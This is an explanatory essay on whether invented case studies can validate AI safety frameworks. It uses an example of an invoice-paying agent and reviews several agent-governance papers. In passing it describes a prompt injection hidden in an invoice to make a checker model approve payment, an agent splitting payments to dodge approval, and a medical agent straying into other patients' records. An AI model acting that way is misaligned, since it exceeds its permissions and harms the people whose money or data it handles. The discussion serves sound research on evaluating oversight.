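# Whether hypothetical case studies can validate an AI safety framework without empirical tests

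## What a conceptual case study is, and what it means to validate a framework

AI safety is the study of how to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. In much of its literature, someone proposes a set of components, rules or procedures that should make an AI system safer, and argues that people ought to adopt it. Such a proposal is called a framework, or an architecture if its parts are technical. Building and testing one takes time and money, and sometimes requires a kind of AI system that does not exist yet, so authors often support a framework with invented cases in which some danger appears and the framework deals with it. How far such cases can validate an untested framework depends partly on what its authors claim for it and partly on what "validate" means.

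Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out) pay its invoices. A second model checks each payment before it is sent, and a person approves the large ones. The framework's claim is that this arrangement reduces unauthorised payments. The case study offered as support describes a forged invoice with a real supplier's name and a stranger's bank account. The agent prepares the payment, but the second model detects that the account does not match the supplier's record, and the payment is stopped.

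That story is an illustrative scenario, an invented situation told in prose to show how a framework should respond. If the story also gave the company a name and a payment system, and followed the forged invoice hour by hour through every component, it would be a conceptual case study, which is an illustrative scenario worked through in detail and presented as a case. The extra detail may well expose gaps in the design, but it doesn't change the kind of evidence, because nobody ran or observed anything.

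Some recent papers on controlling AI agents take a conceptual approach. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes its contribution as conceptual and presents no implementation or experimental results. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) works through a case study of a personal productivity agent, then sketches the measurements that a later implementation study should make.

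### Other things that go by the same names

In most research fields, a case study investigates something that exists or happened. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes such a study of an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. A real system has properties that no author chose, and an investigator may find some that contradict the theory. An equivalent study for the invoice framework would examine a company that had used the arrangement for a year and let an outsider read its payment logs.

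An invented situation can also serve as input to working software. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) describes a structure in which one component proposes decisions and another, the oracle, assesses them. The paper's evaluation runs two scenarios in code, one set in a patient portal. The paper claims that the design can execute, that changes to the governing components alter behaviour without retraining the component that proposes decisions, and that different oracles fit the same structure. It makes no claim about how well the system performs in medicine. *HADA* (2025), an architecture for keeping AI agents in line with an organisation's aims, likewise uses walkthroughs of a working prototype as evidence, and leaves tests under heavy load, extensive alignment testing and the study of user experience for later work. These results are modest, but they are observations because the software, unlike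 a purely written case study, could have crashed or done something its designers did not expect.

Forecast scenarios describe how events might unfold, often with dates, and readers can eventually compare them with what happened. The forged invoice story instead makes a conditional claim, that the checker will stop such an invoice if one arrives. The claim isn't refuted if no forger ever writes to the company, but the story assumes the claim is true rather than testing it.

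### Verification and validation

Engineers use "verification" for checking that a thing meets its specification, and "validation" for checking that it does what people need in its intended use. The checker in the example could pass verification by comparing every account number with the supplier's record, as its specification requires, but fail validation because forgers have learnt to get the record changed first.

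People who build computer simulations have defined these terms carefully. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, divides the work into stages. Conceptual model validation means checking whether the theories and assumptions behind a model are correct, and whether its structure is reasonable for its purpose. Computerised model verification means checking whether the programmers implemented that model correctly. Operational validation means checking whether the output is accurate enough for the intended use. Most of the testing happens during operational validation.

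The division between conceptual validation and empirical evaluation also applies to safety frameworks, even though a simulation imitates a system that researchers can compare it with, while a framework would change a system or create one. Conceptual validation of a framework, sometimes called theoretical validation, means checking by reasoning that its assumptions and structure suit its purpose. Empirical evaluation means measuring what happens when someone builds the framework and uses it, either in a test or in real use.

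Sargent lists three main techniques for the conceptual stage. In face validation, experts on the real system judge whether the model is reasonable. In a structured walkthrough, the developer explains the model in detail to a group of peers, who look for errors. A trace follows one item through each part of the model to see whether the logic holds. The forged invoice story resembles a trace, but a limited one, because it follows one item along one route and the designer does the tracing.

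Sargent says that even at the conceptual stage, researchers should test a model's assumptions with mathematical analysis and with statistics on data from the real system. If a model assumes that customers arrive at random in a particular pattern, for example, they should check when customers actually arrive. The invoice framework makes a similar assumption, that the checker and the agent make different mistakes. Suppose the agent and the checker each miss one forged invoice in twenty (these numbers are also invented). If they fail independently, one forgery in 400 gets past both. If they miss the same forgeries, one in twenty gets through and the checker adds nothing. The story is equally plausible either way, so researchers need data on the two models to find out which is true.

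Sargent says that a designer's theory of how a system will behave cannot be validated if the system does not exist yet, because there is nothing to experiment on. It remains a "proposed" theory. In a later paper, *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (2015), he says the most important factor in validation is whether data can be collected on the modelled system. Without such data, he advises modellers to explore the model's behaviour thoroughly, compare it with other valid models, and not expect very high confidence.

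On this usage, an author who has written only a scenario should not call the framework validated without qualification. "Conceptually validated" can be a fair description if the author spells out its limits, as is done in *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026), a paper from outside AI safety. A digital twin is a computer model that engineers keep synchronized with a physical system, and the paper proposes an architecture that links such models across several domains. Its validation consists of checks for internal consistency, a mapping from requirements to components, and a scenario walkthrough. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* states that none of this replaces field evaluation and that the validation does not cover numerical validity, predictive accuracy or operational safety.

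Two more of Sargent's points matter for safety claims. First, a model is invalid for its purpose if it is not accurate enough under even one set of conditions, and success under many sets does not guarantee success under the rest. Second, the model builder bears the risk of rejecting a valid model, while the user bears the risk of accepting an invalid one. Sargent writes that the user's risk is extremely important in validation and must be kept small. In the invoice framework, the user is the company, which may give the agent more freedom because it trusts the checker.

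The builder of a framework is therefore not well placed to judge whether it is valid. Sargent notes that development teams frequently validate their own models, and he thinks it is usually better for the users or an independent third party to decide. Such outside validation seems uncommon in AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with what AI systems aim at. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28 per cent.

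### Evaluating a design before anyone builds it

Design science is the study of how to build and assess artefacts, and it was developed largely by researchers on business information systems. It suits this question better than simulation in one respect, because it studies proposals for changing the world. *Design Science in Information Systems Research* (Hevner, March and colleagues, 2004) counts vocabularies, models, methods and working systems as artefacts, so a framework on paper qualifies. It sorts the ways of evaluating an artefact into five classes.

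| Class | Methods in it | What it would mean for the invoice framework |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Case study, field study | Follow the arrangement inside companies that use it |
| Analytical | Analysis of structure, of technical fit, of optimality and of behaviour in use | Search the design for routes by which a payment can skip the checker |
| Experimental | Controlled experiment, simulation | Feed in artificial invoices, some of them forged, and count what gets through |
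| Testing | Functional and structural testing | Run the software to find defects, for instance by exercising every path in the code |
| Descriptive | Informed argument, scenarios | Argue from earlier research on payment fraud, or tell the story of the forged invoice |

Scenarios therefore have a recognised place, but Hevner and colleagues say researchers should use descriptive methods only for especially innovative artefacts, where other forms of evaluation may not be feasible. The invoice framework doesn't meet this condition, because the experiment in the third column requires only two language models and a set of fake invoices. A framework for AI systems far beyond today's has a better claim to the exception. Even then, the lack of feasible alternatives only excuses the absence of stronger evidence and doesn't make a scenario more informative.

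A second classification separates showing an artefact in use from measuring how well it works. Peffers, Tuunanen and colleagues (2007), in *A Design Science Research Methodology for Information Systems Research*, describe six activities: identifying a problem, setting objectives, designing, demonstrating, evaluating and communicating. Demonstrating an artefact means using it on at least one instance of the problem. Evaluating it means observing and measuring how well it supports a solution, and comparing the results with the objectives. In one of their examples, the builders of a data warehouse for public health statistics demonstrated it by applying it in several American counties. The evaluation included a comprehensive manual check of the automated reports, which found only minor problems.

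Peffers and colleagues allow logical proof under both headings, so they do not require an experiment for everything. But a scenario covers only the case its author wrote, whereas a proof covers every case that satisfies its premises. Strictly, the forged invoice does not count as a demonstration either, because it describes somebody using the framework when nobody has used it.

In *Evaluations in the Science of the Artificial*, Sonnenberg and vom Brocke (2012) object to the habit of building an artefact first and evaluating it afterwards. They argue that design decisions affect its usefulness far more than anything that happens once it is running, so a researcher who waits until then to evaluate it risks spending a lot of time on an insignificant solution. They also argue that if a design had no claim to truth until someone applied it, researchers could not reason about it or justify reusing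 its parts, and it would be hard to see why designing counted as research.

As a remedy, Sonnenberg and vom Brocke propose a sequence of four checks. The first establishes whether the problem is real, important and unsolved, using literature reviews, surveys and expert interviews. The second examines the written design for qualities such as consistency, completeness and clarity, using logical reasoning, proof, simulation or expert review. The third, after construction, tests a prototype in an artificial setting, which can show that the artefact is applicable. The fourth tests the artefact in a real organisation with real tasks and real users, and they speak of proof of usefulness only at this stage.

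In this scheme, "demonstration" is part of checking the written design, and it means showing analytically that an artefact behaves as intended in a single test case. The forged invoice case does almost exactly that. A paper can therefore truthfully report that it "demonstrates" its framework in one respectable sense of the word without doing so in another, so readers need to look at the method used.

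The argument for early evaluation seems partly right, because a fault found on paper costs much less than the same fault in a running payment system, and a design that fails on paper needs no prototype. Passing is less conclusive than failing. It gives a reason to build the prototype, and Sonnenberg and vom Brocke themselves hold that a researcher must eventually prove an artefact's utility.

*Design Science Evaluation* (Ostrowski and Helfert, 2012) summarises a further division, proposed by the information-systems researcher John Venable, between artificial and naturalistic evaluation. Artificial evaluation takes place in a contrived setting and includes theoretical arguments, mathematical proofs and laboratory experiments. Naturalistic evaluation takes place among real people, systems and settings. Both the invoice story and a trial with ten thousand fake invoices count as artificial, so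 the label alone is a poor guide to how strong an evaluation is. It is more useful to ask, as Ostrowski and Helfert do, whether the artefact causes the observed improvement and whether it works in a real situation. A laboratory trial of the checker could answer the first question but leave the second open.

### Four claims about a framework

The statement "the framework works" combines at least four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Much of the confusion over validation comes from treating them as one claim.

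A framework is coherent if its parts do not conflict. Suppose the invoice framework requires the agent to pay within a day of receiving an invoice, but gives the human who approves large payments three days to respond. Those rules conflict for every large payment, and a careful reader can find the conflict without running any tests. Coherence is a property of the framework's description, so reasoning about the description is the proper way to check it. Sonnenberg and vom Brocke reproduce a table of criteria that reflects this, in which internal consistency applies to models and effectiveness only to working instances. A scenario helps because it makes the author work out how the parts interact, but only along the path the story takes. If the forged invoice is small, the conflict over deadlines never comes up.

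Coverage is the claim that the framework addresses the relevant hazards. Besides the forged invoice, these include a genuine invoice that arrives twice, a large payment that the agent splits into several below the approval limit, and an insider who edits the supplier's record. To support this claim, someone must list hazards from a source other than the framework and match them to the components that deal with them. Another story about an invoice adds at most one hazard to the list and doesn't show which others are missing.

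Feasibility is the claim that somebody can build the system. The direct evidence is building it, which Hevner and colleagues call "proof by construction". Their example is the first expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's judgement. It was unclear whether anyone could build one until someone did. They sensibly add that construction matters as research only if there was serious doubt beforehand. A company can clearly connect two language models to a payment system, but it is less obvious that it can do so at a tolerable cost and without a weekly backlog of held payments.

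Effectiveness is the claim that the framework reduces harm, and it is usually the claim readers care about. Supporting it takes evidence of what happens both with the framework and without it. Effectiveness also depends on facts outside the design. The human approver may look less closely once a model has checked everything, forgers may adapt, and the checker may block so many honest invoices that the staff switch it off. The plan in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* takes some of this into account. It calls for a collection of attacks covering seven kinds of threat and a comparison with rival approaches. It also requires researchers to report safety and usefulness together, since an agent that does nothing is perfectly safe.

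Success on one claim does little to support the others. A framework can be coherent, cover every hazard on a good list, run without a fault, and still prevent no losses because the checker and the agent miss the same errors. The invoice arrangement might cut losses substantially without addressing the risk from insiders. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) keep the claims separate in *UGAF-ITS*. Their software computes how well a catalogue of AI governance controls for transport systems covers three sets of official requirements, and they state that the results do not establish readiness for compliance in operation.

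A claim of effectiveness also raises the question of what would count against it. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, which the philosopher Karl Popper made the mark of a scientific claim. Navaie applies this idea to AI, arguing that researchers should treat safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, meaning tests that a claim would probably fail if it were false. "This arrangement reduces unauthorised payments" is barely falsifiable, because if losses rise, its defenders can reply that they would otherwise have risen further. It would be much easier to refute the claim that, over six months, companies with the checker lose a smaller share of their payments to fraud than similar companies without it, because the figures could show the opposite. The story of the forged invoice could not refute either claim, because its writers chose the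 outcome. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), which proposes an architecture for groups of AI agents in regulated finance, calls its own claim deliberately falsifiable because it specifies candidate statistics, named documents and accountable roles. It then sets out field studies that could substantiate the architecture, with hypotheses recorded before the data come in. Precise wording makes such a claim open to refutation, but the studies are needed to find out whether it survives.

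## Illustrative scenarios written by the framework's own authors

Whoever writes an illustrative scenario chooses the threat, the environment, how each component behaves and the outcome. In the forged invoice story, the threat is a stranger's bank account number, which is exactly what the checker looks for. The environment is a company that keeps accurate supplier records. The checker reads the record correctly, the agent stops when the checker objects, and the company keeps its money.

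The story can end badly if one of these choices changes. If the supplier really has moved to another bank, the checker blocks a legitimate payment. If the forger hides an instruction in the invoice for any AI model reading it to approve the payment, the checker may follow it. If the payment system releases the money after ten minutes unless it receives an objection, a checker that takes longer than that can't stop the payment. A critic could write any of these stories about the same framework as easily as the author wrote the first one.

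The behaviour of the components deserves the most suspicion. "The checker detects that the account does not match" is presented as an event in the story, but it is also the claim that the reader wanted evidence for. Writing a scenario cannot show how often a real model would notice the mismatch on a badly scanned invoice, so the author has to assume an answer, and that assumption largely determines the outcome.

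Authors can give up control of some of these choices. They can take the threat from a published incident, ask someone else to describe the environment, or write the rules as code and run it to see what happens. Each choice they don't control is a chance for the scenario to count against the framework. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 differ a lot in how many choices they gave up control of, and in how closely their claims match what they did.

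### What four recent papers did and claimed

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a governance framework for AI agents. Its nine components range from a register of the agent's capabilities and risks to emergency stops and signed audit logs. The paper illustrates the framework with two invented agents, one that trades on financial markets and one that helps doctors with diagnosis. In one passage, the medical agent stops summarising its assigned patient's record and starts querying the whole database. A component that compares the agent's current goals with its declared ones detects the change, halts the agent and alerts a reviewer. Khan and colleagues wrote both the change and its detection into the scenario, so it doesn't show how often a real detector would miss such a change or halt an agent doing legitimate work.

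In another passage, a hypothetical hospital requires the system to halt, within 200 milliseconds and with at least 99.9 per cent reliability, any unauthorised attempt to read patient records. A hurried reader could easily mistake this example of a requirement for a measured result.

The paper contains a validation plan. A team would run 50 to 100 test cases against an agent and record, among other things, the share of prompt injections (malicious instructions in text that the agent reads) it blocks and the share of data leaks it detects, then combine the measurements into a single score. Khan and colleagues describe the plan in the future tense and report no results from it. Their abstract nevertheless lists, as a contribution, an evaluation methodology that "provides measurable pre-deployment assurance". That fairly describes the method's purpose, but nobody has yet shown that the method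 provides such assurance.

A perfect result on the planned tests would not be enough to support the example requirement of 99.9 per cent reliability. If an agent passed 100 cases, each run once, the usual 95 per cent confidence limit would still allow a failure rate of about 3 per cent, thirty times what the requirement permits. Supporting the requirement would take roughly 3,000 trials without a failure. The plan also doesn't mention running the same agent with the controls switched off, and without that comparison it would be hard to say how much of the safety came from AGENTSAFE.

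Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, specify their evaluation more precisely. Their framework, AgentBound, checks each action an agent proposes against three sources of rules: the agent's permissions, a signed set of rules from its owner, and a description of what the action would do on the target website and whether anyone could undo it. The possible verdicts are permit, review and deny, and the strictest one applies. In their worked example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its permissions allow this, but the owner's rules require a review, so the launch waits for a person to approve it.

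To test AgentBound, Kaul and colleagues designed a benchmark in which every scenario has a correct verdict, fixed in advance. It would measure how often the software reaches that verdict and how many violations get through. Each scenario would be run under four arrangements: permissions alone, permissions with the owner's rules, permissions with the site's description, and all three together. This is a sensible design, because readers could see what each source of rules adds. But Kaul and colleagues say the results will appear in a future release, so the benchmark does not yet provide evidence about whether AgentBound works. The abstract says the paper presents both the architecture and the benchmark, and someone who read only the abstract could assume that the benchmark had produced results.

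The benchmark also doesn't fully test the problem it is meant to address. The paper defines a successful attack as an action that passes the website's access check but goes against the owner's intent, yet the benchmark's correct verdicts seem to follow from the written rules. Suppose an owner never thought to write a rule about suppliers who change their bank details on a Friday night. The agent proposes paying such a supplier, AgentBound permits it, the benchmark marks the verdict correct, and the owner loses the money. A perfect score would therefore show that the software applies its rules, but not whether the rules capture what owners want. Kaul and colleagues accept that enforcement depends entirely on the quality of the rules.

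Butt and colleagues, whose catalogue of governance controls for transport systems was discussed earlier, condensed 154 official obligations into 12 controls and assigned each to vehicles, roadside equipment, the cloud, or some combination of these. They then wrote descriptions of four deployments for their software to process: a city intersection with twelve AI components, a highway with seven, a bus corridor with five, and a rural crossing with two. They state that no transport operator supplied data or reviewed the descriptions.

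Butt and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. Internal verification checks whether the catalogue is self-consistent, scenario demonstration checks whether its properties hold when the deployment changes, and external validation checks whether practitioners agree with it and whether it works in the field. They carried out the first two and list the third as still to be done.

The software calculated that the controls covered, on average, 91.7 per cent of the obligations in each of the intersection, highway and bus corridor scenarios. The figures match because a control becomes active as soon as one of its assigned locations contains any AI component, so the rest of the scenario's description hardly affects the result. Every scenario also scored 100 per cent for traceability, meaning that no link from an obligation to a control to a document was broken. This score could not have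 counted against the framework because, as Butt and colleagues point out, a broken link would have revealed a mistake in the encoded catalogue rather than a limitation of the framework.

When Butt and colleagues regrouped the same obligations into eight controls instead of twelve, none of their measurements distinguished the two versions. They report this and defend the choice of twelve on other grounds, mainly that the merged controls would mix activities from different stages of a system's life. An author writing in prose would probably have missed this problem, because it appeared only when software applied fixed rules to a version of the design that Butt and colleagues had not chosen.

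As a next step, Butt and colleagues also plan to have two independent practitioners classify a sample of 30 obligations using the published instructions. They say the catalogue will need revision if the practitioners disagree too much, however well the software runs.

*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) presents a vocabulary of moves for repairing misunderstandings between a person and an AI system. It defines alignment as the two understanding a concept in the same way for the task at hand. Each of its three examples starts from a breakdown reported in an earlier evaluation of an existing system, rather than one invented for the paper. In one, teachers used AI to write quiz questions from textbook passages, and the questions suffered because the AI had trouble identifying what to focus on. In the repair the paper imagines, the system displays what it treats as important,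 and the teacher removes irrelevant features, such as how often a name occurs, and gives more weight to causes and effects.

Subramonyam and colleagues call these examples "analytic reinterpretations" and explicitly say they are neither evaluations of the original systems nor claims about what users or models actually had in mind.

Scenarios based on real breakdowns are still less independent of the framework than they seem. While developing the framework, the team repeatedly compared its ideas with breakdowns reported in earlier systems and revised any idea that failed to describe a plausible repair. This is a good way to develop a framework, but the result will naturally fit breakdowns of that kind. A breakdown that somebody else picked after the framework was finished would be a harder test. And since no teacher tried the imagined repair, nobody knows whether it takes less effort than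 asking for another question.

### How often authors rely on examples

Mary Shaw's *Writing Good Software Engineering Research Papers* (2003) counts the ways authors back up their proposals. She read the abstracts of 300 papers submitted to the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2002 and sorted them by the kind of validation they mentioned. The validation was an example in 82 abstracts and persuasion in 25, while 84 mentioned none. The conference accepted 43 papers, of which 16 relied on an example and none relied on persuasion.

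Shaw's count suggests that reviewers distinguished between an example and a bare argument. About one in five papers with an example were accepted, compared with one in seven overall. An author who wanted to publish therefore had a good reason to include an example, whether or not readers learned much about the proposal from it. However, Shaw's category includes examples drawn from real systems as well as invented scenarios, and an abstract may omit validation that the full paper contains.

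In *Design Science Research Evaluation*, Ken Peffers, Marcus Rothenberger and colleagues (2012) reviewed 148 articles from journals in information systems, computer science and engineering to find which evaluation methods usually go with which kinds of artefact. They list illustrative scenarios separately from case studies, which have to use a real situation. They hoped that researchers could use the customary pairings to justify their choice of method. Custom is a weak justification, though, because knowing that reviewers will probably accept a scenario doesn't help a reader judge how much to learn from it.

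Researchers also mislabel other kinds of work as case studies. In *Is It a Case Study?* (2022), Claes Wohlin and Austen Rainer examined software engineering articles that reported case studies and cited published guidelines on how to do them. Only about half of the studies were case studies. About 40 per cent were better described as small-scale evaluations, in which researchers try out an idea on a limited example. The label may be even less reliable in articles that don't cite guidelines. Readers who see "case study" in the title of an AI safety paper should check whether it examines a real case.

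No one seems to have done a count like Shaw's for AI safety frameworks. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 AI safety papers, but focused mainly on which risks they addressed and which remedies they proposed. Its search ended in November 2023 and concentrated on peer-reviewed work, so it missed the recent preprints in which many frameworks for AI agents first appear.

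The small, single-coder pilot by Navaie offers some indirect evidence. None of the ten alignment papers it covered cited independent verification, though they came from fields where experiments are common. Four were about training models on human feedback, three about safety evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), two about interpreting the inner workings of models, and one about robustness. Only the four papers on safety evaluation, red-teaming and robustness, where such testing is the subject, reported worst-case or adversarial results. If outside checks are missing even where there are experiments to repeat, they are probably no more common for frameworks that consist of text. Navaie has registered a larger study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

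As a remedy, Navaie also proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, which is itself at an early stage of testing. In an audit of eight papers, agreement on the code's scores reached a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Navaie presents this as evidence that people can apply the code. It does not show whether papers that follow the code make more reliable claims. The paper sets out a four-stage plan for further validation.

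### What a favourable scenario is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate how much a successful scenario should change a reader's mind. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability of the claim.

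In the invoice example, the framework "works" if it cuts unauthorised payments by at least half. The numbers that follow are invented. A reader starts out 50 per cent confident that it works, or at odds of 1 to 1. Authors succeed in writing a favourable scenario 95 per cent of the time when their framework works, and 90 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The second number is high because the author controls everything in the story. It is slightly lower than the first because some bad designs are so muddled that the author can't finish the story.

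The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06. Out of 200 frameworks, half of which work, 95 of the good ones and 90 of the bad ones would come with a favourable scenario. A reader who sees such a scenario should therefore believe that the framework works with a probability of 95 out of 185, which is just over 51 per cent. Compare this with a test that a working framework passes 90 per cent of the time and a failing one passes 30 per cent of the time:

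| Evidence | Chance of success if the framework works | Chance of success if it does not | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author tries to write a favourable scenario | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Someone runs a test | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |

Failing to write a favourable scenario is much more informative than succeeding. If an author controls every detail and still can't make the framework succeed, something is probably wrong with it. Readers seldom learn about these failures, because the author fixes the design, changes the story or abandons the paper. Fixing the design may well improve the framework, but changing only the story makes the eventual success even less informative, because an author who keeps trying will nearly always find a story that works, however good or bad the framework is.

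Ten scenarios by the same author may be worth little more than one, because they share assumptions. An author who assumed in the first story that the checker reads invoices correctly will assume it in the other nine, and if that assumption is wrong, it is wrong in all of them. Even if the scenarios were independent, ten would raise the reader's belief to only about 63 per cent, and it would take 21 to match the single test.

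The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 90 per cent. If the author worked under rules so strict that only half of the bad frameworks could produce a favourable scenario, success would raise the reader's belief from 50 to about 66 per cent. That gain would come from the rules, so readers need to know what they were. Authors could help by reporting who chose the threat, when they fixed the design, and how many drafts ended badly. The evidence is stronger still when outsiders apply a fixed procedure to a design, as in structured hazard analysis.

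Running a test doesn't guarantee a good likelihood ratio either. If someone tests the invoice checker only on forgeries like the one in the story, with a plainly wrong account number, a bad framework might pass 85 per cent of the time. A pass would then raise the reader's confidence in the framework from 50 to 51 per cent, the same as the scenario. The test in the table is better because bad frameworks usually fail it.

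### Why detailed stories persuade

Most readers will raise their confidence in a framework by more than a percentage point after reading a vivid, well-constructed case. Research in psychology suggests this is partly because people often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a simpler one, even though every added detail is another thing that has to be true.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. The researchers asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank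 teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Another of their experiments is more relevant here because it used professionals and a chain of causes. In 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would completely suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the first group and 0.47 per cent for the second. The invasion made the break in relations seem more likely by supplying a reason for it, even though the second group was judging a narrower set of events.

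A conceptual case study supplies reasons in the same way. The forger has a motive, the checker has the supplier's record, and the clerk receives a clear warning, so each step seems to lead to the next. But suppose the company keeps its money only if eight things go right, and each independently goes right 95 per cent of the time (these numbers are also invented). Then all eight go right only about 66 per cent of the time. A reader who finds each step convincing may not notice how much doubt has accumulated.

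Other psychologists have found that imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. John Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) found that imagining an outcome can also affect behaviour. They gave some householders information about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits. About 20 per cent of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47 per cent of the second.

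How easily people can picture an event can also affect how likely they think it is. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told some students about a fictitious disease with symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, and told others it had symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the hard ones made them think it less likely. If this carries over to safety frameworks, a case study could mislead readers by making the success it describes seem more likely and the failures nobody has described seem less likely.

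The effect may not carry over completely to engineers reading about a safety framework. None of these experiments tested that, and buying cable television depends partly on wanting it. The conjunction fallacy also depends on how researchers word the question. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Sixty-five per cent gave a higher figure for the second question. When another group was asked how many out of 100 men were in each category, only 25 per cent made the mistake.

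That last result suggests that readers can ask how many of 100 forged invoices the checker would catch, and how many of 100 honest ones it would block, instead of whether the forged invoice story is convincing. Usually nobody knows these numbers, and asking for them makes that hard to overlook.

### What these scenarios are good for

Scenarios are still worth including, because they are often the best way to explain a design. The rule that the strictest verdict wins is abstract until the reader sees the advertising agent, which has permission to launch its campaign, waiting for a person to approve it. The medical example in AGENTSAFE similarly clarifies "goal drift", which means little to most people until they picture an agent straying from its task into other patients' records. An invented outcome is enough for this purpose, because the reader only wants to know what is supposed to happen.

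Writing out a scenario can also expose steps that the designer forgot. After the checker blocks the invoice, somebody has to decide whether it was forged. The designer may find that the framework gives nobody that job, or gives it to someone who can see only the invoice and not the supplier's record. If the invoice turns out to be genuine, somebody needs a way to release the payment, which a forger might exploit.

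Butt and colleagues found a gap in their framework when they worked through different patterns of ownership in transport systems. The framework ties duties to the places where AI components run, but a company that supplies a trained model and operates nothing has duties with no such place to tie them to. The framework can show that the responsibility is unclear, but resolving it takes a contract, which the framework doesn't provide. An author who describes only cases that go well, and not awkward arrangements like this one, is less likely to find such gaps.

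A scenario can also show that a mechanism is possible. The forged invoice story is a reasonable reply to the claim that a second model could never stop a fraud the first one missed, because it describes a way this could happen using only abilities such models plausibly have, like comparing two account numbers. But a company can't use the story to estimate how many forgeries will get through each year.

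By the same logic, a story in which the framework fails can show much more than one in which it succeeds. If a framework's authors claim that it stops every unauthorised payment as long as certain conditions hold, one possible case in which the conditions hold and the money still goes out refutes the claim, even if the case is invented.

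## Thought experiments and counterexamples

An invented case can refute a claim even though nobody observed it, and scientists have relied on such cases for centuries. In a thought experiment, someone imagines a situation and reasons about what would happen in it. Einstein reached one of the principles of general relativity by imagining a physicist inside an accelerating box. Philosophers still disagree about how thinking can teach anyone about the world, and their disagreement affects how much a reader should learn about a safety framework from a written case.

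### Galileo's falling stones

The standard example comes from Galileo's dialogue *Two New Sciences* (1638), in a passage reproduced in Fowler's *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*. Simplicio defends Aristotle's view that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weights. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, gets him to agree that each falling body has a natural speed, which only a force or resistance can change. Simplicio also agrees that joining a fast body to a slow one will slow the fast one and speed up the slow one.

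Suppose a large stone falls with a speed of eight and a small one with a speed of four. Tied together, they should fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule it should also fall at more than eight, which is a contradiction.

Simplicio objects that the small stone adds weight to the large one, and he doesn't see why the added weight wouldn't add speed. Salviati answers that a load presses only on something that holds it up. A man feels a load on his shoulders while he supports it, but wouldn't feel it if he were falling as fast as the load. Salviati concludes that large and small bodies of the same density fall at the same speed.

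Galileo's argument proves only that three statements can't all be true: that heavier bodies fall faster, that joined bodies fall at a speed between those of their parts, and that two stones tied together count as one heavier body. It doesn't show which to reject, and Simplicio's objection amounts to rejecting the second.

The positive conclusion, that weight makes no difference, requires the further assumption that speed depends only on weight. If two identical stones are tied together, neither holds the other back, so the pair falls at the speed of a single stone despite having twice the weight. If speed never drops as weight rises, it must also be the same at every weight between the single and the double, and repeated doubling and halving extends this to all other weights. The conclusion doesn't follow if speed also depends on shape or on the air.

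Air does affect how objects fall, and the philosopher Brown points out in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* that a real cannon ball lands before a musket ball dropped at the same time. One of Galileo's characters says he has tried this from a height of 200 cubits, and that the cannon ball lands less than a hand's span ahead. Salviati admits to a gap of two finger-breadths over a fall of 100 cubits, where Aristotle's rule predicts a gap of 99 cubits. Imagining the falling stones shows that Aristotle's rule conflicts with other things his followers believed, but somebody had to drop real objects to find out how much difference the air makes.

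The published argument may also be tidier than the thinking behind it. Palmieri (2005) doubts that Galileo ever reasoned this way, because a surviving manuscript from about 1634 suggests that his reasoning was more complicated.

### Where the knowledge comes from

In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher of science Norton holds that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument told as a story. He thinks pure thought can't produce new knowledge of the world, so anything people learn from a thought experiment must come from its premises. In his view, people get those premises from experience, sometimes without putting them into words. If a premise is false or a step is invalid, the argument doesn't support its conclusion, however vivid the story. Norton says he can rewrite every scientific thought experiment he knows of as an argument, including several that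 other philosophers said couldn't be rewritten.

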